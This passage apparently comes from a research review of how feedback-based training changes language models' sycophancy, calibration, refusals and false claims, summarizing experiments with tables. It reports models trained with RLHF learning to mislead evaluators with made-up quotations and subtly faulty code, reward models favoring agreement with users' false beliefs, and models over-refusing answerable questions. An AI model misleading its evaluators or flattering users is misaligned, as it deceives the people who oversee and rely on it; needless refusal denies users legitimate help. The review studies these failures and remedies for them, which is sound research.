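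The proposed remedy is to change the prompt so that, for example, a user asks for five jokes about coffee, each with its probability, instead of one joke. In creative writing, this raised diversity to between 1.6 and 2.1 times the level with an ordinary prompt and recovered about two-thirds of the base model's diversity. The result suggests that much of the variety remains accessible after training, but it doesn't confirm the explanation, because the prompt might work even if something else caused the narrowing.

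### Higher approval without higher accuracy

The studies above measure what raters and reward models prefer, but not how training a model on those preferences affects raters. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* by asking people to judge models' responses from before and after RLHF, on tasks with known correct answers.

The first task used QuALITY, a set of questions about long passages. The model received a passage of about 5,000 tokens and a question with two possible answers, then chose one and argued for it. Thirty-five evaluators, many of them teachers, writers or editors, had three minutes to decide which answer was right. They could consult the passage, but reading it all at an ordinary speed would have taken about 15 minutes. In the second task, ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to decide whether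 a program solved a problem, and they could write and run their own tests. The evaluators didn't know which model had written a response, saw each question only once, and earned more for correct judgements.

The researchers used three rewards. For the passages, they used one reward model trained on people's judgements of similar arguments and another trained on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare responses from two models. For the programming tasks, a program earned a reward if it passed the two simplest tests for the problem. The researchers chose this rule because evaluators in a pilot study had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. The rule's verdicts had a correlation of 0.59 with the evaluators' verdicts, compared with 0.63 between evaluators.

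| Reward used in training | Change in approval (points) | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong responses accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judgements of similar arguments | +6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Chatbot Arena preferences | +9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Two simplest program tests | +14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Evaluators approved of the trained models' responses more often, but the responses were barely more accurate. The last column covers only problems that the model got wrong both before and after training, so the increase there can't come from a change in which problems it failed. With the first reward, evaluators chose the wrong answer 58.5% of the time after training, which is worse than chance.

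Less careful work by the evaluators doesn't explain the results, because they used the full three minutes on passages from both models and spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model (558 seconds compared with 540). Depending on the reward, between 71% and 90% of evaluators made more errors after the model was trained, so the increase wasn't due to a few gullible people.

Judging from the responses themselves, a better explanation is that training made the models' errors more plausible without making the models right more often. Before training, the model often argued for a wrong answer with irrelevant evidence, or began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other. The trained model argued more consistently and invented more convincing evidence. For a question about free access to research journals, for example, it supported the wrong answer with a made-up quotation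 full of economic statistics, and the evaluator cited those statistics as a reason to agree. In programming, the trained model's faulty code often passed every test the evaluators wrote, while the original model's faulty code usually failed the first. The trained model's code was also harder to read.

When Wen and colleagues rewarded actual correctness instead, accuracy improved, and evaluators accepted wrong responses far less often than with the imperfect rewards. This is strong evidence that the problem came from the reward rather than from reinforcement learning itself. Training can produce misleading responses without any intention to deceive, because arguments that seem convincing earn more reward and so become more common.

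The programming result is less surprising than the passage result because the reward directly favored programs that passed simple tests, whether or not they worked. Both tasks used models of about 7 billion parameters, each trained for a single task. A large assistant trained on many kinds of feedback might become more accurate as well as more persuasive. The experiment therefore shows that approval can rise without accuracy improving, but it doesn't measure how often this happens in current products.

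### From raters' bias to the learned reward

Shapira and colleagues connect bias in comparisons with changes in a model's behavior. Their formula for the optimum, covered earlier, shows that sycophancy increases if agreeing responses are positively correlated with $e^{r/\beta}$ under the base model. They also analyze when reward learning produces a reward with this correlation.

When a user states a false belief, a response can agree with it or correct it. Shapira and colleagues consider every pair of one agreeing and one correcting response, and average the log-odds that raters prefer the agreeing one. They prove that, with unlimited data and preferences that fit the Bradley-Terry model, the reward model scores agreeing responses higher on average exactly when the average log-odds are positive.

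Agreement can win most comparisons and still have negative average log-odds. Suppose raters prefer agreement 60% of the time in nine pairs out of ten but only 1% of the time in the tenth, where the agreeing response is absurd. Agreement wins 54% of all comparisons, yet its average log-odds are $0.9 \times 0.41 - 0.1 \times 4.60 = -0.09$, because raters' strong rejection of the obvious falsehood outweighs their mild preference for the plausible ones. The reward model therefore scores correction higher on average. As explained earlier, a higher average may not be enough to favor correction under strong optimization pressure.

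Real preferences never fit the Bradley-Terry model exactly, so a second theorem allows for error. If the reward model's predicted preferences are off by two percentage points on average, and all probabilities lie between 10% and 90%, the reward model is certain to score agreement higher once the average log-odds of raters preferring it exceed $0.02/(0.1 \times 0.9) \approx 0.22$, which corresponds to raters choosing agreement about 56% of the time. Below that level, the theorem gives no guarantee either way.

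Shapira and colleagues measured how often reward models score agreement with a user's false belief higher than a correction. They used factual questions from Sharma and colleagues' test set and included a user's mistaken belief in each prompt. For each prompt, a model generated 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user, and publicly available reward models scored all of them. The agreeing responses had the higher average reward on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts. This share was slightly higher when the user challenged an earlier answer than when the user only suggested a wrong one, and it was similar across several reward models.

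This usefully updates the 2023 results because it covers reward models from several developers. The rewards favored correction on most prompts, but an average over many prompts would not show the minority where training pushes towards the falsehood.

The researchers then tested whether the reward gap predicted behavior. They split the prompts by whether agreement or correction scored higher, and used best-of-$N$ sampling on responses from an SFT model. As $N$ grew, sycophancy rose on the prompts where agreement scored higher and fell on the others. This is partly expected, since a reward that favors agreement will tend to select it, but the test does show that a gap measured on another model's responses carries over to new ones. An RLHF-trained version of the model was also more sycophantic than the SFT model. The experiment involved no raters, however, so it doesn't establish that biased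 comparisons caused the reward gaps.

Raters might favor agreement because it seems kinder or because they share the user's mistake. Shapira and colleagues suspect, but did not test, that shared mistakes are a worse problem when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the responses. If they are right, training on ratings from a product's own users is riskier than training on ratings from hired, independent raters. OpenAI reported giving too much weight to short-term feedback in a 2025 update to GPT-4o.

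Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward of any response that agrees with a false belief. In the notation used here, the smallest sufficient penalty is

$$\lambda = \max\Big\{0,\ \beta \ln \frac{m_1}{m_0}\Big\},$$

where $m_1$ and $m_0$ are the average values of $e^{r/\beta}$ among agreeing and correcting responses in the base model. Suppose half the agreeing responses score 1.5 and half score 0.5, while every correction scores 1.1. Agreement has the lower mean reward, but at $\beta = 0.2$ the high-scoring half would still make it more common. A penalty of 0.26 exactly cancels the increase. Among all the distributions that avoid an increase in sycophancy, the penalized optimum is the closest to the one that ordinary RLHF would produce, so it keeps as much as possible of what training achieved.

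The penalty only stops training from making sycophancy worse. If the base model agrees with a false belief 40% of the time, a model trained with this penalty will too. Developers also need to know which beliefs are false, since penalizing all agreement would discourage the model from confirming true ones. And they need a detector that recognizes both stated and implied agreement and makes no errors that the model could learn to exploit. Shapira and colleagues didn't train a model with their penalty, but they cite experiments by Papadatos and Freedman (2024) in which subtracting a similar signal reduced sycophancy under best-of-$N$ sampling.

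Yao and colleagues found that when a user objected to an answer and named an alternative, most post-trained models gave up high-confidence answers as often as low-confidence ones. As noted earlier, a base model that is almost certain of its answer should change little under feedback-based training, but that certainty may not often protect the answer in conversation.

### Helping raters find errors

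In the Anthropic data and the ratings collected by Hosking and colleagues, raters penalized factual errors, but raters can penalize only the errors they detect. Anything that helps them check a response should therefore improve the feedback.

Giving raters more time is one way to help them. The correct answers in the passage task came from groups of three to five people with no time limit, so careful readers can answer these questions. But the first reward model used by Wen and colleagues had also learned from people with no time limit, and training on it still produced misleading arguments. Perhaps the reward model learned what a good argument looks like without learning to check it against the passage. If so, better raters would not be enough, because the reward model would also need to do some checking.

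Hosking and colleagues recommend using trained, well-paid annotators, or carefully combining judgments from several annotators per response. Combining judgments helps when raters make different mistakes but not when most of them share a misconception, which is also why majority voting among a model's answers failed on TruthfulQA.

Other language models can help raters by criticizing a response, writing tests for a program, or arguing for opposite answers in a debate. Wen and colleagues list several experiments with such methods but note that most didn't test them on subtle, misleading errors, which are the ones raters most need help with. Automatic detectors can also fail on these errors. One detector almost perfectly recognized faulty code from a model deliberately trained to write it, but did little better than chance on code from Wen and colleagues' RLHF model.

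Sharma and colleagues found that Claude 2's reward model selected more truthful responses when they placed a short exchange before each conversation, in which the user asks for truthful answers and the assistant acknowledges the request. The reward model's parameters were unchanged, so it could evidently detect some falsehoods that it didn't penalize by default.

For the hardest misconceptions, Sharma and colleagues sampled 4,096 responses from a model instructed to be sycophantic. Claude 2's reward model picked a sycophantic response about 75% of the time. A judge that always preferred truthful responses still picked a sycophantic one about 25% of the time, because the model sometimes gave no truthful answer to choose.

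## Experiments on how feedback training changes accuracy, confidence and abstention

Most feedback training rewards responses that people like or a checker accepts, but doesn't directly reward honest confidence. Experiments show that this training can help models recall facts they learned in pretraining. It can also make them overconfident, stop them from declining questions that have no answer, and teach them false claims from their own reasoning.

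### Confidence

OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 contains the best-known measurement of calibration before and after post-training. On multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a test of academic and professional knowledge, OpenAI compared the probability that the model gave each option with how often that option was right. The calibration error rose from 0.007 (less than one percentage point) in the base model to 0.074 in the post-trained model, about ten times as large. This compares only one pair of models and doesn't separate the effect of reinforcement learning from that of other post-training stages. Later work on open models is consistent with this result. As described earlier, Leng and colleagues found that models stated higher confidence after preference training, and a 2025 study linked severe entropy collapse in RLVR to worse calibration.

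A reward for correct answers can have this effect even if the reward is always accurate. Suppose a model answers many two-option questions. On each, it gives its preferred option 60% probability, and that option is correct 60% of the time. The model is perfectly calibrated, but its sampled answers are right only $0.6^2 + 0.4^2 = 52\%$ of the time. If it always gave its preferred option, it would be right 60% of the time and earn more reward. But its implied confidence would then be 100%, a calibration error of 40 percentage points.

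If training only sharpens the distribution in this way, the original confidence may be recoverable. For example, raising the odds of one answer over another to the fifth power turns 60% confidence into 88%, and sampling at a temperature of 5 turns it back into 60%. Changing the temperature cannot undo training that changes which answer the model prefers.

### Refusing unanswerable questions

Song, Shi and Zhao (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, tested what happens to abstention when every training problem has an answer. They used PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that predates GRPO, to train four models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on about 40,000 competition mathematics problems. Every prompt included an instruction to reply "I don't know" if the model didn't know the answer, but that reply never earned a reward. As explained earlier, never rewarding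 abstention tends to make it rarer.

After training, the models rarely declined questions that had no answer. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct refused 30% of unanswerable word problems before training and 8% after it, while the other three models refused 1% or less after training. Training removed most refusals, but they were already uncommon, with the models' average refusal rates starting between about 0% and 20%.

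One problem asked which number someone had erased from a list of consecutive integers, given the average of the rest. Song and colleagues had deleted the condition that the list started at 1, which left many possible answers. The trained model assumed that the list had 18 numbers and answered 37. A final-answer checker never catches this kind of plausible falsehood in training if every training problem is solvable.

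The researchers then replaced some training problems with unanswerable versions and rewarded the model for refusing to answer them. OpenAI's o3-mini wrote these versions, for example by deleting a condition or making it vague. The table compares ordinary training with training in which 10% of the problems were unanswerable.

| Model | Unanswerable word problems refused | Unanswerable factual questions refused | Accuracy on GSM8K | Accuracy on AMC 2023 |
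|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% → 81% | 1% → 94% | 90% → 88% | 55% → 47% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8% → 85% | 9% → 99% | 90% → 85% | 57% → 50% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0% → 79% | 1% → 70% | 83% → 79% | 15% → 12% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0% → 4% | 16% → 35% | 80% → 80% | 57% → 47% |

The small mathematics model learned to refuse reliably only when at least 30% of the problems were unanswerable. It may have refused so rarely at first that training had few refusals to reward.

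Accuracy falls more as the share of unanswerable problems grows, because refusing earns more reward relative to answering. Suppose a model can't tell which problems are unanswerable. With a 10% share, refusing everything earns 0.1 on average, and answering everything earns 0.9 times the model's accuracy on the solvable problems. Refusing therefore earns more only on types of problem that the model solves less than 11% of the time. With a 50% share, refusing earns more at any accuracy below 100%. As the share rose from zero to 50%, average accuracy on solvable problems fell from about 55% to 45% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 36% to 25% for Llama. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct stayed between 50% and 53%, so it was probably better at telling unanswerable problems from solvable ones.

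Song and colleagues' experiment shows that a small change in the training data can restore refusal, but not that the models refuse the right factual questions. They conclude that the models learned to recognize the limits of their own knowledge, because refusal also rose on unanswerable factual questions, such as where all aliens are located. But all five of their tests with answerable questions were mathematical, so a model that refused 99% of factual questions, whether or not they had answers, would get the same score on the factual test.

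### Better recall of stored facts

A model can also give fewer false answers by getting more questions right. In the experiments described earlier, Yang and colleagues rewarded correct answers to short factual questions, which raised accuracy on new ones. They also trained the same three models with other methods, including rejection fine-tuning, in which a model repeatedly samples answers and learns to imitate the correct ones. The table gives average accuracy across the three models.

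| Further training | TriviaQA | Natural Questions | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.9% | 24.8% | 20.5% |
| SFT | 57.3% | 26.2% | 25.8% |
| DPO | 57.5% | 25.5% | 21.2% |
| Rejection fine-tuning | 59.5% | 29.7% | 24.9% |
| Reinforcement learning | 65.2% | 39.1% | 27.1% |

These scores come from greedy decoding, which always picks the model's most probable next token. Sharpening alone wouldn't change that choice, so reinforcement learning must have changed which answers the models ranked first. A majority vote among 32 samples from the original models, which captures much of what sharpening could offer, brought only small gains. The advantage of reinforcement learning varied across datasets, and SFT did nearly as well on PopQA.

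Most of the improvement came from hard training questions. Yang and colleagues trained separate copies of the models on questions the original model had never answered correctly in 128 attempts. These copies achieved 83% of the full improvement on average, compared with 31% for copies trained on questions the original usually got right. A correct answer that is too rare to appear in 128 samples can still turn up during training, and the reward then makes it more common. SimpleQA's questions were apparently too hard for this to work.

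Part of the measured gain may come from the grading. A language model graded the answers in both training and testing. In a check of 200 answers, its grades matched human grades for 89% of the answers from before training and 95% of those from after. Every disagreement was a right answer that the grader marked wrong. If these rates held for the full tests, about six points of the measured gain would come from the grader marking fewer right answers wrong. The sample is too small to establish that figure.

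Higher accuracy doesn't necessarily mean fewer falsehoods, as in the Canberra example. Abstaining earned no reward, so the trained models may also have given false answers to questions they used to decline.

Zhang, Kaniselvan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Improves Traversal of Parametric Knowledge in LLMs*, designed a stricter test of whether training gives a model access to facts it has already stored. They searched a large body of text for the subjects and answers of PopQA questions, and used only questions that the model got wrong in all three attempts. They trained the model on questions whose subject and answer never appeared together in the text, and tested it on questions whose subject and answer often did. The training and test questions asked about different kinds of relation, so the model couldn't just reuse an answer pattern learned for one relation.

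Reinforcement learning raised accuracy on the test questions from 0% to 10.1% for an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and to 7.1% for a 30-billion-parameter one. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on the same data reached 1.0% and 0.6%. Even without training, a model will sometimes answer a question correctly on the fourth attempt after failing three times. Such chance successes could explain the SFT results but probably not the larger gains from reinforcement learning. After reinforcement learning, the models still missed about nine in ten of these facts. Text counts are also only a rough guide to what a model saw in pretraining.

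The researchers also varied the training method for the smaller model. Training it to imitate a fixed set of its own correct answers gave 2.4%. Drawing new answers from the current model for every batch raised this to 9.6%, close to the 10.1% from GRPO, which also makes wrong answers less likely. The percentages are consistent with a test of 208 questions, and on a test of that size the last two would differ by one answer. Zhang and colleagues therefore attribute the gain to repeated sampling from the current model and think that learning from wrong answers adds little. Yang and colleagues disagree because, in their tests, rejection fine-tuning did much worse than reinforcement learning even though it also sampled from the latest model. The two groups used different questions and training setups, so the disagreement remains unresolved.

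Zhang and colleagues think that reinforcement learning teaches a model to search its memory in steps. When asked which procedure has the medical code 57.95, a reasoning model recalled the chapter of the coding system, then the range of codes within it, and finally the answer, replacement of a urinary catheter. On a test of such codes, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 scored 78% when asked directly, compared with 54% for DeepSeek-V3, which is not a reasoning model. When the prompt told both models to work through the hierarchy of codes, V3 rose to 72% and R1 to 79%. V3 had evidently stored many of the facts it failed to give when asked directly. But the two models' training differed in several ways, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, and a later pair of DeepSeek models scored the same as each other on PopQA when asked directly.

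Other evidence suggests that reasoning helps recall. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) reports that recall was 6.9% worse on average when the researchers made reasoning models skip their written reasoning. Adding "think step-by-step" to the prompt improved recall by 0.8%, which suggests that the reasoning these models learned from mathematics and programming isn't yet the best kind for recalling facts.

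### False claims in rewarded reasoning

A model that recalls related facts before answering has more chances to state something false. If the reward depends only on the final answer, GRPO gives every token in the response the same advantage. When a model writes that Mount Everest is in Arizona, retracts that, and then correctly names Everest as the highest mountain, the reward reinforces the false claim along with the correct answer.

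Atmakuru and Goyal (2026), in *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training*, tested whether models learn such claims. They used GRPO without a KL penalty to train six open models from the Qwen3 and Olmo families on 3,609 TriviaQA questions. A second set of runs used the same number of questions from QuALITY, the reading test. The models had to answer the QuALITY questions from memory, so the researchers first trained the base models on the texts and then on example answers.

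For each usable training question, the researchers took one response with a correct final answer. GPT-4.1-mini found a false claim in the response's reasoning, checking claims against the story for QuALITY and against web pages for TriviaQA. It then wrote a multiple-choice question with the false claim and three plausible alternatives as options. The researchers asked the model being trained these questions at its starting point and at eight later checkpoints.

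Their memorization score is the average rate at which a model chooses a false claim after the update that rewarded it, minus the rate at the last checkpoint before that update. On QuALITY, for example, Qwen3-4B chose these claims 69.8% of the time before the update and 75.7% afterwards, a score of 5.9 points.

One comparison group used claims from responses with wrong final answers, which GRPO makes less likely. The other used claims from questions held out of training. The table gives averages over the six models, in percentage points. Its last two columns come from a version of the test in which "None of the above" replaced one of the alternatives.

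| Source of the false claim | Choosing the claim, QuALITY | Choosing the claim, TriviaQA | Choosing "None of the above", QuALITY | Choosing "None of the above", TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct final answer | +5.7 | +4.0 | −8.2 | −6.3 |
| Wrong final answer | −0.2 | −2.0 | +10.4 | +5.5 |
| Held-out question | +0.5 | −0.1 | +1.1 | −1.2 |

Across both datasets, recall of rewarded claims rose by 4.83 points, compared with 0.17 for claims from held-out questions. The models also became 7.23 points less likely to choose "None of the above" for rewarded claims. The strongest evidence that the reward caused these changes comes from the wrong final answers. These also came from training, but their recall didn't rise in the same way, and the models became more likely to reject them.

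Retracting a claim made almost no difference to memorization, which on TriviaQA averaged 3.8 points for claims that the model later retracted and 3.9 for the rest. A manual check found that about one in ten retraction labels was wrong, but errors at that rate would shrink a real difference by only about a fifth. The result makes sense because the retraction comes after the claim, so making the retraction more likely doesn't make the claim less likely.

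Memorization was generally strongest on hard questions. Atmakuru and Goyal suggest that this results from how GRPO calculates advantages. With rewards of 0 and 1, if only one of eight responses is correct, its advantage is 2.65 after GRPO divides by the standard deviation. If seven are correct, each has an advantage of 0.38. A false claim in the only correct response is therefore reinforced about seven times as strongly as a false claim in one of seven correct responses. This is a problem for developers because hard questions also gave Yang and colleagues their largest gains in recall.

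The multiple-choice test shows whether a model has become more inclined towards a claim, but not how often it would state the claim unprompted. On many questions all four options were false, so choosing one is weak evidence that the model would normally assert it. Even before training rewarded the claims, the models chose them more often than the 25% expected by chance, and usually more than 60% of the time on QuALITY. "None of the above" also differs from "I don't know", because it rejects the other options.

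Two further checks address part of this problem. In a sample of 200 TriviaQA questions, 39 happened to include the true answer among the alternatives. On those 39, the model chose the true answer 27 times at the start and 15 times after one pass through the training data, while it chose the false claim 8 times at the start and 14 times after. The second check measured the probability the model gave the false claim when shown only the original question. This probability rose sharply after the rewarded update and stayed higher, while claims from held-out questions showed no comparable rise. Neither check measures how many more false statements users would see.

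The effect lasted through a second pass over the training data and was about the same size with PPO. A KL penalty with $\beta = 0.001$ reduced it by only 0.52 points on QuALITY. That penalty is very weak, so a stronger one might still help.

Meanwhile, the models' accuracy on held-out questions rose over two passes by an average of 8.9 points on QuALITY and 3.2 on TriviaQA. But between 27% and 55% of the sentences in a sample of rewarded reasoning contained a false claim. A developer who checked only final answers would see the accuracy gains and miss these claims.

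### Errors caused by imitation

Supervised fine-tuning can also damage factual accuracy by making a model forget facts it could previously recall. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, using simple questions such as the capital of a country. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on 8,000 facts it could reliably recall and 8,000 it couldn't recall, then tested it on other facts it could reliably recall before training.

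In the first one or two passes through the data, the model learned the question format and answered 93% of the test questions correctly. As it learned the new facts, its accuracy on facts it already knew fell to 78%. A copy trained only on already known facts finished at 96%, which indicates that the new facts caused the loss.

One possible cause, as Schulman suggested, is that examples with unfamiliar answers teach a model to guess. To test this, Kaplan and colleagues trained models on invented facts about places. When the places had realistic names, such as "Bergadena", the models began to make mistakes about real cities. When the names were random codes, the models forgot almost nothing, even after a million new facts. A general habit of guessing should have caused similar damage in both cases, so the researchers conclude that new facts interfere with old ones that the network represents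 similarly. But they tested only questions that the models could already answer before this training, so the results don't show whether fine-tuning encourages guesses about things the model never knew, which was Schulman's main concern.

Kaplan and colleagues prevented most of the forgetting by keeping the model close to an earlier version of itself. They first trained a copy on known facts, then penalized the model for diverging from the copy's output distribution as it learned new facts. Accuracy on old facts fell by about 2 points from its peak instead of 15, and the model still learned nearly all the new ones. Training only the attention layers also protected old facts, but the model learned just 1% of the new ones.

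Fine-tuning on ordinary instruction data did less damage. After training on 15,000 examples from Alpaca, a public dataset of instructions and responses, accuracy on known facts was 2.6 points below the original model's and 7.4 points below the highest level in any run. With the penalty for moving away from the earlier copy, accuracy ended 3.1 points above the original model's, and an AI judge rated the responses slightly higher than those from ordinary fine-tuning.

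Imitation can also teach a model to sound as if it is recalling carefully without teaching it to do so. Zhang and colleagues tested a Qwen2.5-32B model trained on DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning. It scored 37.5% on the medical codes, compared with 48.2% for a reasoning model of the same size and family. The researchers read 40 of the imitating model's wrong responses and found that in 80% of them it used words such as "wait" but kept its first guess.

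## Experiments that reward factual accuracy directly

Developers can discourage guessing by scoring abstentions above errors, and they can base rewards on fact-checks of whole essays as well as short answers. In experiments with small and medium-sized open models, such rewards have often cut the rate of false statements by more than a third. They can also favor responses that avoid errors by saying less.

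### From fixed pairs to fresh samples

The first attempts replaced human preferences with automatic judgements of accuracy. In *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality*, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) ranked responses either with a retrieval system or with a method that needed no outside source, then used DPO to train Llama 2 on the rankings. On new topics, a larger share of the model's claims was correct than when Llama 2 was trained with RLHF. In *FLAME*, Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024) found that ordinary SFT and preference training often led to more false claims, partly because the training text contained facts the model didn't know. They redesigned both stages to favor factual responses, and the model still followed instructions well.

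DPO's fixed pairs become outdated as the model changes. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of this on CRAG, a set of factual questions that come with retrieved documents. An 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model answered 43.5% of the questions wrong before training and 43.7% after DPO. Repeating DPO with fresh pairs lowered the error rate to 29.5% in the third round, but it rose to 33.9% in the fourth. GRPO, which samples new answers throughout training, lowered the error rate to 19.4%.

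### Scoring abstentions separately

The TruthRL reward is 1 for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer. By the earlier threshold rule, answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining when the model is more than 50% likely to be right. GRPO applies this rule without measuring the model's confidence. If a group of eight samples contains two right answers, five wrong ones and one abstention, the average reward is −0.375. The abstention's reward of 0 is above that average, so abstaining becomes more likely. If right answers outnumbered wrong ones, abstaining would become less likely.

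The table compares this reward with other methods on CRAG, using the same Llama model. In the two-value version, abstentions and errors both score −1.

| Training | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.8% | 43.5% | 7.7% |
| SFT on correct answers | 50.7% | 49.3% | 0.0% |
| SFT with some "I don't know" answers | 48.4% | 33.1% | 18.5% |
| GRPO, two-value reward | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% |
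| GRPO, TruthRL reward | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |

The two-value reward produced the most right answers and almost eliminated abstention. Scoring abstentions separately reduced the share of right answers by 3.7 points and the share of wrong answers by 20.1 points.

Wei and colleagues also varied the reward for abstaining. The thresholds below follow from the rule.

| Reward for abstaining | Threshold | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
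|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| +0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

Raising the reward for abstaining from 0 to 0.5 cut right answers by 6.1 points and wrong answers by 3.6. About 63% of the lost answers were right, which fits a model that has stopped answering when its confidence is between 50% and 75%. The researchers prefer a reward of 0, but their main score, right answers minus wrong ones, also gives abstentions 0. If the score gave half a point for each abstention, the model trained with the 0.5 reward would do better, scoring 51.6 compared with 49.2 for the model trained with 0.

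Training a model to abstain can make it refuse questions it could answer. The SFT model trained with "I don't know" examples abstained on 91% of GSM8K's mathematics problems and solved 2%. The TruthRL model, also trained only on CRAG, abstained on 3% and solved 85%, slightly more than the original model. On a set of difficult CRAG questions that almost no method answered correctly, the TruthRL model abstained 84.5% of the time. Together, its results are better evidence of selective refusal than results from a test that contains only unanswerable questions.

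A poor checker can still make a model abstain too often. When Wei and colleagues replaced the language model that graded answers with simple rules, the trained model gave almost no right answers, got 3.6% wrong and abstained on the rest. This could happen if strict matching rejects right answers in unexpected wording. If a model is right 60% of the time but the checker accepts only half of those answers, answering earns an average reward of $0.3 - 0.7 = -0.4$, and abstaining earns more.

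A much smaller reward for refusal can also reduce wrong answers. *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gave 1 for a right answer, 0.1 for a refusal, 0 for a wrong answer and −0.2 for a response in the wrong format. With these rewards, refusing earns more on average than answering only when the chance of being right is below 10%. Qwen3-4B was right in less than 4% of its attempted answers on SimpleQA, so refusing still earned more there. Its wrong answers on SimpleQA fell from 70.6% to 13.0%. On the easier TriviaQA, wrong answers fell from 65.9% to 28.9%, while right answers rose from 33.7% to 45.4%.

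This caution depended on the prompt. In a separate experiment, Wang and colleagues included the instruction to say "I don't know" when appropriate in only half the training prompts, then left it out of the test prompts. The model no longer refused any unanswerable questions. Developers who use this method may therefore need to keep the instruction in the deployed system's prompt.

### Rewarding honest confidence

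A model can instead give an answer together with its confidence, and leave the user to decide whether that is high enough. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained models to do this with a method called RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards). If $c$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $q$ is the stated confidence, the reward is

$$R = c - (q-c)^2.$$

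The squared term is the Brier score, a standard measure of the accuracy of probability forecasts. If the answer has a probability $p$ of being right, the expected reward is

$$p - \big[p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2\big] = p^2 - (q-p)^2.$$

The last term is zero when $q=p$ and lowers the reward otherwise, so the model earns the most by stating its actual chance of being right. An answer with a 60% chance of being right earns 0.36 on average if the model states 60%, 0.27 if it states 30% and 0.20 if it states 100%. When $q=p$, the average reward is $p^2$, so the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

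Some other scores that reward honest confidence lack this second property. If the penalty were the negative logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome, an answer with a 60% chance of being correct, stated with 60% confidence, would earn $0.6 - 0.67 = -0.07$ on average. A deliberately wrong answer stated with zero confidence would earn 0, so the model would get a higher reward for the wrong answer.

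Damani and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 base model using GRPO without a KL penalty. They took the questions from HotpotQA, which requires combining facts from several paragraphs, and removed some of the relevant paragraphs to create uncertainty. The last two columns are averages over six other datasets.

| Training | Accuracy, HotpotQA | Calibration error, HotpotQA | Accuracy, other tests | Calibration error, other tests |
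|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Reward for correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

On the other tests, rewarding only correctness made calibration worse, while RLCR roughly halved the base model's calibration error, to 21 percentage points. That is still too large for a user to take the model's stated confidence literally.

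A model can also be well calibrated on average even if its confidence doesn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. A model that is right 62% of the time could assign 62% confidence to every answer and have no calibration error. On HotpotQA, the RLCR-trained model gave a right answer higher confidence than a wrong one about 69% of the time, where chance would be 50%.

RLCR can preserve information that narrowing removes from the output distribution, because a model's stated confidence can stay accurate even when it always gives the same answer. The model trained only for correctness usually settled on an answer while reasoning, so the probability of the answer's tokens was a poor guide to whether the answer was right (calibration error 0.36). But Wei and colleagues point out that a calibrated model will still state falsehoods if it always answers, so someone has to act when the stated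 confidence is low.

### Checking long answers

A long answer can mix true and false claims. VeriScore, an automatic checker, breaks a response into separate claims, searches the web for evidence and uses a language model to decide whether the evidence supports each claim. The share of supported claims is a poor reward on its own, because an answer with one safe claim scores as well as a detailed answer with fifty true ones.

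Counting the claims doesn't solve the problem either. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, asked a model in an early experiment who Leon Wildes was. It correctly identified him as an immigration attorney, said it had few details about him, and then listed many true facts about immigration law. They therefore used a reward with three parts:

$$R = \frac{F}{T+1} + \lambda\ln(1+F) + \mu\,b,$$

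where $F$ is the number of supported claims, $T$ is the total number of claims, and $b$ is 1 if an AI judge prefers the answer to one from the original model. The constants $\lambda$ and $\mu$ set the weight of detail and overall quality. Training with GRPO lowered the hallucination rate by an average of 23.1 percentage points on six tests, and the answers contained 23% more supported claims. But the researchers used VeriScore in training and in evaluation, though in different implementations, so some of the gain may come from writing claims that VeriScore tends to accept.

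In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025) tried a simpler reward called binary retrieval-augmented reward (binary RAR). A language model compares the whole response with retrieved web text, and the response earns 1 if the model finds no contradiction and 0 otherwise. They trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO and a KL penalty. The table gives the share of false claims in long answers, the share of short answers that were wrong, and the score on AlpacaEval, in which an AI judge compares responses to ordinary requests.

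| Training | False claims, long answers | Wrong short answers | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.9% | 60.6% | 54.7 |
| DPO on factuality rankings | 53.4% | 57.2% | 53.0 |
| RL, AI judge of overall quality | 65.4% | 58.4% | 55.0 |
| RL, VeriScore | 40.6% | 42.3% | 42.2 |
| RL, binary RAR | 37.5% | 27.6% | 53.9 |

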